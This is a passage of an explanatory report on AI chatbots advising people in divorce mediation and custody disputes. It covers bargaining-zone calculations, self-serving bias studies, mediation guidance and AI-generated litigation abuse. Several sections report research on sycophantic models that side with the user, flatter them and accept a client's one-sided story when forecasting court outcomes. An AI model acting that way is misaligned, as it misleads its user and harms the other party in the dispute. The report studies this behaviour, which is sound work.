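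Yet mediators already tell people to get advice before agreeing, and people commonly call a lawyer during a break. Consulting an AI assistant is similar. If Maria can't afford a lawyer, banning her phone could take away her only source of advice while leaving a richer spouse free to call his lawyer. The main difference between the two kinds of advice is that professional rules require a lawyer to keep the conversation confidential.

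Tom could also get this kind of help. The table compares what a mediator can do about each source of power with what an AI coach can do for one person.

| Source of power | What a mediator can do | What an AI coach can do for its user |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Propose an expert whom both spouses share | Replace some paid advice |
| Information | Ask both to exchange financial records | Explain the records and spot gaps |
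| Verbal skill | Give each spouse time to speak | Draft and rehearse what to say |
| Willingness to wait | Agree a timetable with both | Work out what a delay would cost |
| Fear | Screen for it, separate the spouses or stop | Suggest where to get help, if the user mentions it |
| Control of the child's time | Propose a temporary schedule | Suggest schedules and trades to offer |

An assistant could tell Tom that he doesn't have to answer today, and help him practise saying that he wants to see the pension valuation first. It could also tell him that he would do well to refuse the $216,000 offer, which the mediator can't do without taking his side. Coaching can therefore help the quieter spouse while the mediator stays impartial. It provides a small part of the help that McEwen and colleagues wanted from lawyers. Lande has built a free coach on ChatGPT for this sort of preparation. It takes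 parties, lawyers or mediators through checklists about their goals, options and missing information, and doesn't predict results.

But nobody directs the assistant to the quieter spouse. Whoever opens the app gets the help, and in the British survey by JUSTICE, users were more often in work than non-users. Some of the most anxious people may also gain little from it, as in the workplace experiment by Duddu and colleagues. A mediator can put Maria and Tom in separate rooms if one is afraid of the other, but the assistant can't. If a violent husband reads his wife's phone, asking the assistant for advice could put her in danger.

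### Guidance from mediation bodies

Most official guidance concerns mediators' own use of AI. The Family Mediation Council's *Guidance on the use of AI in Family Mediation* (2026) tells British family mediators to check what a tool produces, get clients' consent and consider whether using it could make them look partial. It doesn't advise them on what to do when a client uses a chatbot. When the standards board approved the guidance in January 2026, it considered writing a separate document on clients' use of AI (*FMSB Meeting Wednesday 14 January 2026 Approved Minutes*). The board also expected AI to increase the number and complexity of complaints about mediators.

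The Civil Mediation Council (2026), which covers British mediators outside family law, goes further on AI predictions of how a court would decide, which people now cite in negotiations. The council thinks a party who cites one should disclose that it came from AI, and possibly which tool produced it, so that the others can question it. This would help Tom if Maria told him that a judge would give her 55%, but not if she kept the prediction to herself and used it to decide which offers to turn down. The council surveyed mediators about their experience until July and is writing fuller guidelines.

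The most direct advice comes from Virginia Courts' *Best Practices for the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Technology*, dated July 31, 2026, which tells mediators to set ground rules on AI for the parties as well as themselves. It also tells them not to ignore the possibility that a party is using AI without the others' knowledge, and to avoid technology that gives one party an advantage. Read strictly, that last point would rule out Maria's assistant unless Tom had one too. But a lawyer also gives one party an advantage, and mediators don't exclude lawyers for that reason.

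Confidentiality is a firmer reason for limits on AI use. If the mediator has Tom hand over his bank statements to correct an imbalance of information, Maria may want to paste them into a chatbot. Legal Aid NSW's *Using AI in family law*, updated in June 2026, tells people in the Australian state of New South Wales not to put the other side's financial disclosure into a public AI tool. So Maria may have no right to give the chatbot the documents that would make its advice most accurate. The same guidance also forbids using AI to record or transcribe a mediation.

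Burns doesn't want a ban either, and suggests bringing the assistant into the open, as a mediator might with a relative who is advising someone in the background. A mediator could ask each spouse privately, before the first session, what help they are getting. If Maria mentions her chatbot and agrees to tell Tom, he can get one too or ask for time to see a lawyer. Maria could also deny getting help, and a mediator on a video call can't see what else is on her screen. Before anyone signs, the mediator can ask both spouses to put their phones away and explain in their own words what they are giving up.

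## Does advice based on one side's account make settlement harder?

A mediator hears from both Maria and Tom, but Maria's chatbot usually has only her account. If its advice makes her expect too much from a judge, or convinces her that a reasonable offer is an insult, she may turn down a settlement that would leave them both better off. People also make this mistake without AI, and economists and psychologists have studied it for decades.

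### Judging a case from an assigned side

*Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein, Samuel Issacharoff and Colin Camerer, 1995) reports the best-known experiment on this question. Pairs of participants took opposite sides of a Texas lawsuit in which a motorcyclist sued a car driver for $100,000 after a crash. Both sides read the same 27 pages of testimony. A judge had awarded $30,560 based on the same material, but the participants didn't know that. Each participant guessed the judge's award and said what settlement a neutral outsider would consider fair. To encourage accuracy, the experiment offered a bonus for guesses within $5,000 of the actual award.

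Each pair then had six five-minute rounds to settle. A round without a deal cost each side $5,000 in pretend legal fees, up to $25,000, and if they never agreed, the judge's award applied. According to Autor's lecture slides, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (2006), some participants learned which side they were on before they read the testimony, while others learned it afterwards, just before the negotiation, so they had formed their opinions without a side to favour.

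Pairs who knew their sides from the start were less likely to settle. But when the researchers accounted for how far apart the two people's judgments were, the timing no longer seemed to matter. This suggests that knowing their side led people to read the testimony in its favour, which psychologists call self-serving bias, and that the resulting disagreement prevented settlement.

Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment on computers. Settlements were again rarer when people knew their sides first, but the effect was much smaller, and the statistical analysis favored there being no effect. They still consider the replication a success, because the result went in the same direction and biased weighing of the legal arguments accounted for all of it. This bias probably prevents settlement less often than the original experiment suggested.

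There is also some evidence from real workplaces. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews a study of Pennsylvania teachers' unions and school boards that found the same bias in whose pay each side chose for comparison. The bias was also associated with failed negotiations. But the study wasn't an experiment, and Autor points out that the representatives may have given self-serving answers as a bargaining tactic.

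In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) used the motorcycle case to test a remedy on 98 business students, whose results counted towards their grades. In about half the pairs, both people first read that disputants often overlook weaknesses in their own case, and then had to write down the weaknesses in theirs.

| Result | No list | Both sides listed their weaknesses |
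|---|---|---|
| Pairs that failed to settle | 35% (9 of 26) | 4% (1 of 23) |
| Average gap between the two predictions of the award | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Average legal fees per pair | $27,308 | $13,478 |

A warning alone doesn't seem to help. In earlier research by the same group, telling participants about the bias changed neither its size nor the number of settlements. Participants expected their opponents to be biased but thought themselves immune.

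The improvement is large for a few minutes of writing, though 49 pairs is a small sample and some students may have guessed what the researchers hoped to see. When Stark and Milyavsky tested 468 law students, listing weaknesses made the students' predictions of a ruling less biased, but not their views of a fair settlement. That limit matters in a divorce because Maria might accept that a judge would divide the property equally and still refuse an equal split if she thinks she deserves more.

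### How much disagreement a settlement can survive

Maria and Tom can settle only if the least she will accept is no more than the most he will concede. If *M* and *T* are the amounts that Maria and Tom each expect the judge to award her, and *c* with a letter stands for each person's trial costs, this means that

*M* − *c*ₘ ≤ *T* + *c*ₜ, or, rearranged, *M* − *T* ≤ *c*ₘ + *c*ₜ.

Their combined costs are $40,000, so their expectations can differ by at most that much, or 10 percentage points of the $400,000 they own.

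If the chatbot tells Maria to expect 60%, or $240,000, she will refuse anything below $220,000. That is also the most Tom will concede if he expects an equal split, so the bargaining zone shrinks to a single figure, at which neither of them gains by settling. If the chatbot had told her 61%, no deal would be possible. The table shows other combinations.

| Share Maria expects | Share Tom expects her to get | Least she accepts | Most he concedes | Bargaining zone |
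|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | $180,000 | $220,000 | $40,000 wide |
| 55% | 50% | $200,000 | $220,000 | $20,000 wide |
| 60% | 50% | $220,000 | $220,000 | One figure |
| 55% | 45% | $200,000 | $200,000 | One figure |
| 60% | 40% | $220,000 | $180,000 | None |
| 60% | 60% | $220,000 | $260,000 | $40,000 wide |

If Maria and Tom both use chatbots, and each chatbot overstates its user's prospects by five percentage points, the zone shrinks as much as it does when Maria alone overestimates hers by ten. If both wrongly expect Maria to get 60%, they can settle as easily as before, although Tom will pay too much.

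A slightly inflated forecast can even make Maria richer. If she expects 55% and they settle in the middle of the zone, she gets $210,000 instead of $200,000. If the forecast causes a trial, she ends up with $180,000. So if they would otherwise have been certain to settle, the false forecast leaves her better off on average as long as the chance of a trial stays below one in three. Tom loses money whether they settle or go to trial. But Maria can bargain for $210,000 without a false belief. If she knows that anything above $180,000 beats a trial, she can give way before the talks collapse.

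Settlement can fail even when the gap between the two sides' predictions starts out smaller than the fees a deal would save. In *Creating Convergence*, pairs who settled made predictions that were $6,562 apart on average, while the predictions of pairs who didn't settle were $41,800 apart. A pair that never settled would pay $50,000 in fees, so at first there was still a little room for a deal. But after one failed round, settling could save only $40,000, which was less than the gap. Divorcing couples like Maria and Tom face the same problem. Settling can't recover what they have already spent on lawyers, so the longer they hold out, the closer their predictions must be for a deal to make sense.

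Talks can also fail without bias, because one side has information the other lacks. *Does Overconfidence Lead to Bargaining Failures?* discusses this as a second common explanation. If Tom knows about a debt that Maria has never heard of, they can sincerely expect different rulings even if neither is biased.

### What a chatbot does with one side's story

Experiments on sycophancy show how validation affects people's judgment, but they haven't tested how those people then negotiate. The effect on judgment matters because Maria may reject a deal that seems unfair to her, just as she may reject one because of her forecast.

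Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, versions of Claude and Gemini, and open models from Meta, DeepSeek and others. The models approved of users' actions 49% more often than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and strangers vote on who was in the wrong. Voters had blamed the writer every time, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of the posts on average.

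Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives for eight turns with a chatbot set either to validate them or to disapprove of what they had done. On a seven-point scale, people with the validating chatbot rated themselves about one point more "in the right" and were half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger among the other 1,605 people, who imagined themselves in someone else's conflict and read one reply. Participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict. After a disapproving reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% after a validating one.

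People trusted the validating chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again. Participants often described it as "objective" or "fair" even when it had only echoed them, so Maria might mistake flattery for a second opinion. The validating replies also included less about the other person's point of view, which she would need to predict Tom's next offer.

These experiments compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral chatbot, so it's unclear whether approval or disapproval changed people's minds. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one among 1,099 people. After one conversation about a conflict, people who used the sycophantic chatbot didn't blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than people who used the neutral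 one. Some of the difference that Cheng and colleagues measured may therefore come from criticism making people humbler.

Cheng and colleagues also report that people often took "neutral" replies as approval. If so, a chatbot that politely avoids taking sides could leave Maria about as sure of herself as one that flatters her. To change her mind, it would have to present Tom's side of the argument.

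Ibrahim and colleagues also followed 1,364 people for three weeks. By the end, those who had discussed personal problems with a sycophantic version of GPT-4o were nearly as inclined to ask it for advice as close friends and family. They were slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions than people who had used a neutral version (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), but they spent as much time with others and were no more certain of their views. When 500 other people tried unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, which suggests that people who can choose their own coach will often choose one that agrees with them.

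### When the chatbot has both accounts

Maria could paste in Tom's version of events as well as her own. That would give the chatbot more facts, but it might still favour her because she is the user.

For *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) wrote 60 disputes, ranging from a quarrel over dirty dishes to conflicts about work, inheritance and child custody. For each dispute, they told the same facts once from each party's point of view and gave the model both accounts in full. They varied only the order of the accounts and which one was labeled "my side". The model then had to say in one word which side it would take.

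Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, favoured the user in all 60 disputes. GPT-4.1 favoured the user on average but leaned against them in a minority of disputes. The label's average effect on GPT-4.1 was as large as a change from a 1% to a 99% chance of siding with someone. Both models had the other party's account, so missing facts can't explain why they favoured the user.

Telling the models to be fair didn't solve the problem. Qwen remained strongly biased whatever the instructions. GPT-4.1 became less biased when told to ignore which party was the user, but it favoured the other party when told not to be sycophantic. A user who was in the right could therefore get worse advice by asking the model not to flatter her.

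Hiding the user's identity worked better. Christian and Mazor replaced "my side" and "their side" with labels such as "Person D" and "Person Q" and gave the dispute to a fresh copy of the model, so its answer couldn't depend on which person was the user. They then showed this blind answer to the original model, which still had the user's identity. GPT-4.1 adopted the blind answer 79% of the time and Qwen 85%. But GPT-4.1 adopted it somewhat more often when it favoured the user (83%) than when it didn't (76%), so a little of the bias returned.

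Another test checks whether a model would clear both people in the same conflict. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) describes the test, which uses 1,591 pairs of stories. Each pair starts from a Reddit post in which voters found the writer not at fault, and a second version retells the story from the other person's point of view. The model sees one version at a time and has to say whether the writer was in the wrong. If it clears both writers, it has sided with whoever was speaking. If a couple separately consulted a chatbot that did this, its answers would strengthen each person's sense of having been wronged.

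Yang and colleagues mainly investigated where sycophancy comes from. In three small open models, most of it was already present by the end of the training stage in which models learn from example answers. The next stage, in which models learn from users' preferences between answers, is often blamed for sycophancy, but it increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons. If larger models develop in the same way, companies can't fix the problem just by changing how they use people's ratings.

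### Legal advice built on the client's story

A legal forecast affects settlement most directly, since it sets the least favorable settlement the client will accept. *DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 26 models question a client before giving a legal opinion. For each of 461 Chinese and American court cases, legal experts wrote down what one party believed and what the court found. An AI system played the client, who knew only the party's version. The model under test had up to ten turns with the client before it wrote its analysis, and a panel of other AI models graded the result.

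GPT-5.5 did best, collecting 84% of the relevant facts but interpreting only 58% of them in line with the court record. Claude Opus 4.7 collected 73% and interpreted 53% correctly. Zhang and colleagues regard a large difference between the two scores as a sign of sycophancy, in which the model accepts the client's story without testing it. But ordinary legal mistakes could also cause such a difference, so the scores don't show how much of it is due to sycophancy.

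In one case, an employee believed their employer owed them performance pay. Claude Opus 4.6 collected 95% of the facts, and the conversation supported everything in its analysis. But it interpreted only 10% of the facts correctly, because it accepted the employee's theory of underpaid wages without checking whether a contract or policy promised the performance pay. An employee who took that analysis into a meeting would expect far more from a court than the employer would, and the two sides might be unable to settle.

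The models also did worse with clients who deferred to them or said little than with clients who argued. If the same is true with real people, a frightened spouse who gives short answers would get a poorer forecast than a confident one. The American cases all came from federal courts, though, so none was an ordinary divorce.

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 are the newest models tested in any of these studies, and most of the evidence on sycophancy comes from much older ones. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, which may examine a user's account more thoroughly, but none of these studies tested them.

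### Friends, lawyers and users who are right

Maria's sister has also heard only Maria's side, as has Maria's lawyer at their first meeting. Lawyers are subject to self-serving bias too. In Spamann (2024), law students argued a mock Supreme Court case on randomly assigned sides. Over 50% of those representing the party that brought the appeal predicted that it would win, compared with under 20% of those on the other side. Asking them to answer as neutral observers made no detectable difference. *Role Induced Bias in Court* (Engel and Glöckner, 2014) describes a similar result from a study of a university cheating case, in which investigators favoured the side they worked for even though they had been told to be fair and objective.

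One-sided advice isn't new, and a chatbot can be better than Maria's sister without being perfectly impartial. But a lawyer will soon receive letters and documents from Tom's side, and may know how local judges usually rule. In New Jersey's early pay disputes, Ashenfelter and colleagues saw signs that lawyers had talked some employers into more realistic offers. By contrast, the chatbot learns about Tom only what Maria tells it. She may unintentionally leave things out, because negotiators tend to remember more of the facts that favour them, as Thompson and Loewenstein (1992) found in *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict*.

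How chatbots compare with friends is less clear. The Reddit voters were strangers and may have been harsher than friends would be, so Cheng and colleagues' figures probably exaggerate the difference between asking a chatbot and asking a friend.

Some users are also right. If a husband has hidden an account and keeps calling his wife paranoid, she may need to hear that her suspicion is reasonable. She would be wise to refuse a settlement until she has seen the records, even though her refusal would count in a study as a failure to settle. The Reddit posts all came from people whom others had judged to be in the wrong, so they show how models respond when approval is undeserved. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment with real conflicts, nobody established who was at fault, so some of the people who became less willing to apologise may have done nothing wrong.

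A chatbot can support someone without inflating its forecast. It can tell Maria that her anger at Tom's lie makes sense and also that the lie may not change how a judge divides the house. Whether it should take her side is a separate question, but even a loyal adviser should give her an accurate forecast in private. If she goes to trial expecting $240,000 and the judge awards $200,000, she still has to pay the $20,000 in costs.

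### Getting a more accurate forecast

Maria can ask for the forecast before she tells the chatbot which side she is on. In a new conversation, with the chatbot's memory of her turned off, she could describe the marriage, assets and debts of "Person D" and "Person Q" and ask how a court in her state would probably divide the property. This method draws on the 1995 experiment, in which people judged the case better before they had a side, and on Christian and Mazor's blind test. She should read the answer herself instead of asking her usual chatbot to interpret it, because GPT-4.1 was less willing to accept a blind answer that went against the user.

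Hiding her identity won't supply facts she has left out, so Tom's own messages would be more useful than her summary of them. Her wording may also reveal which person she is, for example if she writes that Person D "sacrificed everything" and Person Q "claims to be busy".

An assistant could also ask her to list the weaknesses in her case before it gives a forecast, such as that Tom paid the mortgage and that she once agreed in writing to let him keep the car. It would be easier to end each reply with a reminder that the chatbot has heard only one side, but this would probably do little, since warnings about bias didn't help in Babcock and colleagues' research. Listing weaknesses did help in their experiment, but people wrote the lists themselves, and nobody knows whether reading a list written by a chatbot would work as well.

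In *Creating Convergence*, both sides made the lists. If only one person corrects an inflated forecast, the other may get most of the benefit. Suppose Maria expects to get 60% and Tom expects her to get 40%, so no deal is possible. She uses the blind test and lowers her expectation to 50%. Now they can settle, but only at $180,000, the least she will accept and the most Tom will concede. She would be no better off than after a trial, while Tom would save the whole $40,000 that a trial would have cost the two of them. To get a share of that saving, she has to change Tom's forecast too, perhaps by sending him the state's rule on dividing property or asking a mediator to explain it to them both.

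## When does coaching become manipulation or harassment?

Sending Tom the state's rule on dividing property is an honest way for Maria to change his expectations. She could also change them by lying about what her lawyer told her, or wear him down until he signs whatever she sends. An AI coach can help with all three, and its wording may be equally polite each time.

Model Rule 4.1 of the American Bar Association, which most states have adopted in some form, covers part of this problem for lawyers. It forbids them to knowingly make a false statement of material fact or law to anyone other than the client. (A fact is material if it could affect the other person's decision.) The official comment allows some posturing, because negotiators don't ordinarily treat an estimate of value, or a statement about what settlement a party would accept, as a statement of material fact.

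Under the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 06-439 (2006), a plaintiff who would take $150 may insist on $200. But an employer's lawyer may not tell a union that a benefit will cost $100 per employee when the lawyer knows it will cost $20.

Parents in a custody dispute also take positions and make factual claims, though nobody sets a price. The table applies the distinction between the two to Maria's case and adds pressure and abuse, which a rule about false statements doesn't cover.

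| Category | What Maria does | Why it belongs there |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | She tells Tom, truthfully, that their daughter is exhausted on Mondays, and asks him to bring her home at five on Sundays instead of eight | He can check the reason and answer it |
| Permitted bluffing | She says she won't accept fewer than five nights a week, though she would settle for four | Negotiators expect people to overstate their limits |
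| Deception | She says the school counsellor recommended fewer nights with Tom, which the counsellor never did | The claim is false and could change his decision |
| Pressure | She threatens to tell his parents about his debts unless he accepts her schedule tonight | The threat works through shame and has nothing to do with the child |
| Abuse | For months she sends him dozens of messages a day, questions their daughter about his visitors and files a motion whenever he is late | The pattern controls his life instead of settling anything |

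Tolerance for bluffing depends on both sides knowing that it is customary. Lawyers who negotiate every week know that "my client will never accept that" is rarely meant literally. Tom has been married to Maria for eleven years and may believe her if she says she will never accept an offer, so she could mislead him with a bluff that wouldn't mislead a lawyer.

Some bluffs about custody are also crueller than lying about a price. In Mnookin and Kornhauser's example, a father pretends to want custody. A lawyer could defend this as a statement about what settlement he would accept, which the rule tolerates. But the bluff works because the mother is afraid of losing her child, and many people would call it manipulation whether or not it breaks the rule.

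Half-truths are easier to classify. The comment doesn't require a lawyer to volunteer facts that would help the other side, but it treats a partly true but misleading statement as a false one. Suppose Maria has accepted a job with night shifts that starts next month. If she tells Tom she is home every evening, that is true today, but he will agree to a schedule that relies on evenings when she will soon be at work.

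Some pressure is a normal part of bargaining. Maria may tell Tom that she will ask a judge to decide if they can't agree by June, because either of them has the right to go to court. Her threat to tell his parents about the debt is different because telling them would hurt him without resolving anything about their daughter. In some places, a threat like that could be a crime.

Rule 4.1 binds neither Maria nor her chatbot. A court may cancel an agreement that one spouse won by fraud or threats, but Tom would first have to discover the lie and then pay to prove it. If Maria falsely types that the counsellor recommended fewer nights, the chatbot has no way to check. But it has enough information to refuse if she asks it to make the message sound as though the counsellor agrees with her.

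### What the assistant adds

People threatened and deceived their former partners before chatbots existed, but often in messages that looked threatening. An assistant can turn Maria's outburst that Tom will never see the child again into a courteous paragraph about reviewing the current arrangements. Tom may be just as frightened, because he knows what she means, but a stranger would see nothing wrong.

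Maria can also tell the assistant what hurts Tom. The AI agents in Cosentino and colleagues' car negotiations made poor use of what they knew about the other side, but Maria can supply the judgment those agents lacked. The assistant can also use the same information to make a message kinder. If it knows that Tom hates conflict, it can suggest that instead of calling him, Maria send a short written proposal that he can consider alone.

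An assistant also doesn't get tired. Maria's sister would eventually go to bed, and an angry person with nobody to talk to may cool down by morning. The chatbot will write a ninth draft at 2 a.m., although it could suggest waiting until the next day.

In court, the volume of AI-written filings does the most damage. *Sounding Right, Being Wrong*, an article by the American law firm Rumberger, quotes a March 2026 opinion by Judge Lott of a Florida appeals court about people who use AI to write their own court papers. Because "the cost to generate the content is so low", they can submit a great deal of it. The opponent and the court then have to work out why something that sounds right is wrong, which tends to take more effort than an ordinary appeal by someone without a lawyer. Lott was describing inexperienced people who include an argument to see what happens, so someone can exhaust an opponent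 this way without meaning any harm.

Someone who does mean harm can profit from causing it. Suppose Maria can produce a motion in fifteen minutes, and Tom's lawyer needs two hours at $300 an hour to answer it. Fifty motions would take her about twelve hours and cost him $30,000. If Tom expects her to file them unless they settle, his expected cost of going to trial rises from $20,000 to $50,000. An equal split at trial would then leave him with $150,000, so he would now accept a settlement that gives Maria up to $250,000.

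Maria's limit is still $180,000, so the bargaining zone has grown from $40,000 to $70,000 and its midpoint has moved from $200,000 to $215,000. Settling at the midpoint now gives Maria $15,000 more, although her legal claim is no better. An outsider might think the process worked well because the couple settled. The threat is weaker if Tom expects the judge to make Maria pay his lawyer or to reject the motions unread.

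### Abuse through the courts

Coercive control is a pattern of domination in an intimate relationship through threats, isolation, surveillance or dependence. Separation removes some of the means of control. A husband who used to check his wife's phone and hold her bank card may lose access to both when she moves out. But if they have children, or a court case is still open, she can't stop dealing with him. She could lose the case if she ignored a motion the way she can ignore a text message.

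Litigation abuse means using court proceedings to harass, exhaust or stay in contact with someone. Each new motion may force a parent to read another account of her failings, find old documents, pay a lawyer or miss a day's work. A hearing may put her in the same room as the person she left. Tactics outside court, such as repeated reports to the police, a school or a child protection agency, can have the same purpose. The agency has to take each report seriously because it could be true.

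A Washington State law that took effect in 2021 defines abusive litigation without treating every persistent parent as an abuser. The two people must be current or former intimate partners, and a court must already have found that the person filing committed domestic violence against the other. The main purpose of the litigation must be to harass, intimidate or maintain contact. The case itself must also be flawed, such as by including a claim that has no evidence behind it or that a court has already rejected. A judge can then require the person to get permission before filing anything more.

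The first condition protects victims who have to go to court often, but it leaves out people who have never been able to prove the violence. It also wouldn't help someone whose former partner wasn't violent during the relationship but began filing motions after it ended.

The survey of American court mediation programs showed that violence is common in family cases, but we can't infer from this how common litigation abuse is. A violent partner may never file anything, and a victim may have to file repeatedly to get a protection order enforced.

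Evidence that AI is making such abuse worse comes mainly from people who work on the cases. Stenlund reports that family lawyers warn AI can be used to overload the other side with repeated, unfounded filings. Futurism interviewed lawyers and paralegals about self-represented people who file "oceans of documents" in support of weak or groundless claims, including in some divorce and custody cases. Most of the interviewees were anonymous, and lawyers who have to answer these documents will remember the worst ones. Their accounts show that such filings occur in family cases, but not how often, or how many filers intend to harass the other side.

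### The Florida divorce

The best-known example is a Florida man who represented himself in his divorce and filed at least 145 motions. In May 2026 an appeals court ordered that his future filings be rejected unless a lawyer signed them.

Maariv's *הבינה המלאכותית השתלטה על הגירושים* (Hebrew for "Artificial intelligence has taken over divorce") describes a man who filed at least 145 motions and later filed documents hundreds of pages long that he had written with the help of AI. It is unclear whether he also used AI for the motions. He may already have been a relentless litigant, and AI may mainly have made his filings longer.

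Stenlund doesn't name the ruling, but it is probably *Avery v. Beauzil*, which Florida's Fourth District Court of Appeal issued on May 27, 2026. The state, month and penalty match. According to Rumberger, the court told its clerk to reject the man's future filings unless a member of the Florida bar signed them. He also had to find a lawyer for his pending cases or risk having them dismissed. The judges wrote of one of his arguments, "This Court has seen this AI-hallucinated argument often."

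*Florida Panel Says ADA Doesn't Entitle Pro Se Filer To Use AI* (Perez, 2026) describes a ruling from the same court system on the same day, almost certainly this one. The judges penalised the man for AI-generated filings with misleading arguments and false citations. They also found that the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) gave him no right to use AI. A later Florida opinion, *Capital Standard v. U.S. Bank National Assoc* (2026), describes the ban in *Avery* as "due in part to" AI hallucinations, so they weren't the only reason for it.

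If *Avery* is the divorce case, the judges' stated concerns were the quality of the husband's papers and the burden on the court. None of these accounts mentions a finding that he was abusing his wife. A former spouse has to deal with 145 motions whether they were filed to punish her or because the person filing them sincerely believes that the court keeps getting it wrong.

The penalty may also have given her only limited relief. As Perez describes it, the ban covers filings with the appeals court. It wouldn't by itself stop new motions in the trial court, where a divorce begins and most arguments about money and children take place.

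The same appeals court imposed a similar ban in November 2026 on someone with legal training, a disbarred lawyer who had filed more than 70 documents in a trial court since April 2025, many of them AI-generated. The judges called abusive AI filing "a serious threat to the orderly administration of justice" (Hill, 2026, *Disbarred attorney 'flooded' court with AI filings, panel says*).

Requiring a lawyer's signature helps only if the lawyer filters out bad arguments. Lawyers usually have reason to, because they charge for their time and can face discipline. But *Judges Warn That AI-Generated Lawslop Is Getting So Bad* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that three Florida appeals judges criticised a family lawyer for using AI to produce "frivolous, scattershot arguments". The requirement could also prevent a parent who can't afford a lawyer from presenting a good argument later. In Washington, a judge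 decides whether a new filing may go ahead, which takes more of the court's time but doesn't depend on the parent's income.

### Telling a victim from an abuser

Suppose someone writes to a chatbot: "My ex ignores my messages about our daughter and turns her against me. Help me write something firm, and help me keep a record of everything for court." The writer could be a mother whose violent ex-husband is withholding their child, or a violent ex-husband whose former wife has stopped answering because he sends forty messages a day. He may describe himself as the victim to gain an advantage or because he believes it.

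Victims and abusers can make identical requests because they need some of the same things. A dated record of incidents helps a victim prove a pattern, but it can also be a record of surveillance. A firm message can set a boundary or deliver a threat. The chatbot usually has only the user's account, whereas a judge would also hear from the other parent.

Cheng and colleagues found that chatbots often side with users who are in the wrong, so an abuser may get support he doesn't deserve. The same bias could also harm victims. A woman who has spent years hearing that everything is her fault may tell the chatbot that she provoked her husband, and a chatbot that accepts her account will agree. However, the sycophancy experiments didn't test partner abuse directly.

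A more suspicious assistant would also turn away people who need help, and those it accuses may not ask again. In an invented example, 1,000 people ask for help documenting a former partner's behaviour, and 100 of them are abusers. A filter that refuses 80% of the abusers and 10% of everyone else turns away 80 abusers and 90 people who needed help, so more than half of its refusals are mistakes. Even a fairly accurate filter can have this problem if abusers are a small minority of those asking.

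An assistant can judge a request more reliably by what the person wants to do than by guessing who they are. One factual message about Friday's handover is reasonable whoever sends it, and so is a record of what happened at the writer's own door. Faking a counsellor's recommendation is wrong even if a victim does it, and so is planning to keep contacting someone a court has told the sender to leave alone. An assistant can help with the first two requests and refuse the others without deciding which parent to believe.

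This approach fails when each request is harmless but the number of requests causes harm. If a user starts a new conversation each evening, a chatbot without memory of earlier ones may not detect that it has written 300 polite messages to the other parent. With memory turned on, it might detect this and ask whether that parent has replied to any of them. But a victim's log of 300 incidents would look just as repetitive, so the count alone wouldn't show which person was afraid of the other.

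### Calmer messages

Most people who run a message through a chatbot probably want to avoid a fight. Sean Schmergel, a divorce lawyer interviewed by Washingtonian, tells clients to be concise, cordial and respectful. He has also helped them draft emails, which is expensive at a lawyer's hourly rate but almost free with a chatbot.

Some co-parenting apps now include such help. OurFamilyWizard, which lawyers often recommend because it keeps a record of messages, has had a feature called ToneMeter for years. The original version flagged problems with a message's tone, and a newer AI version can also suggest neutral wording.

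The other parent benefits too. Tom would rather read the calm version than the furious one, and without Maria's insult he has less reason to send one back. But neutral wording can also remove affection. Sanford Ain warns that couples who can still talk to each other may lose the chance to show that they care about each other and want to get along. An impersonal message won't help Tom decide whether Maria still respects him as a father.

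A tone check also can't show that a message is harmless. "Please confirm by six, or I will have to raise your debts with the judge again" contains no insult. It may be a fair reminder, or it may be the thirtieth message that day. After that many, the other parent might reply in capital letters, and a tool that checks one message at a time would flag only that reply. Grillo described the same problem for angry mothers in custody mediation.

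### Can a polished surface fool a judge?

Cheryl New, a lawyer interviewed by Washingtonian, had a custody case in which the other parent's messages became much more cooperative once litigation began. New says the parent was still "quite vitriolic" when speaking to her client. She gave the court messages from before and after the change, including some later ones that the parent had visibly pasted from ChatGPT.

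The other parent had also printed out the chatbot exchanges, including the original prompts. New obtained the printouts through discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant evidence. The judge could then compare the prompts with what the parent had sent. New calls the cooperation "a total sham" and says the case went badly for the other side.

This account comes from the lawyer who exposed the messages. Exposing them depended on luck, because there were older messages to compare, the parent pasted carelessly, and the prompts existed on paper. If someone had used a chatbot since before the separation and kept no copies of the prompts, their messages might look entirely cooperative. Detection also gets harder as chatbots improve at matching a person's usual style.

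The comparison can also make a sincere parent look dishonest. Maria types furious drafts and asks the chatbot to make them calm, as a sensible friend would advise. Her messages to Tom would show the same sudden improvement as those in New's case, and her prompts would look much worse than anything she sent him. If a judge treats every angry prompt as the truth about a parent, parents will have a reason to stop using a tool that keeps their anger away from the other parent. New's evidence was stronger because the parent in that case was still hostile in speech.

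Coaching can improve a parent's messages more easily than the parent's behavior. A judge can check whether Maria brings their daughter to handovers on time, answers reasonable questions and keeps the promises in her messages. The full record also shows how many messages she sent and at what hours, which a few selected examples would not. If Tom says that her polite messages frighten him, the judge can ask what happened the last time he refused one of her requests.

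## What changes when the opponent is an employer?

An employee who has never made a legal claim often faces an organisation that has dealt with dozens, whereas both parents in a custody case are usually new to the courts. Even with a chatbot, the employee may still be at a large disadvantage, so one-sided help could be fairer against an employer than against a spouse.

### One-shotters and repeat players

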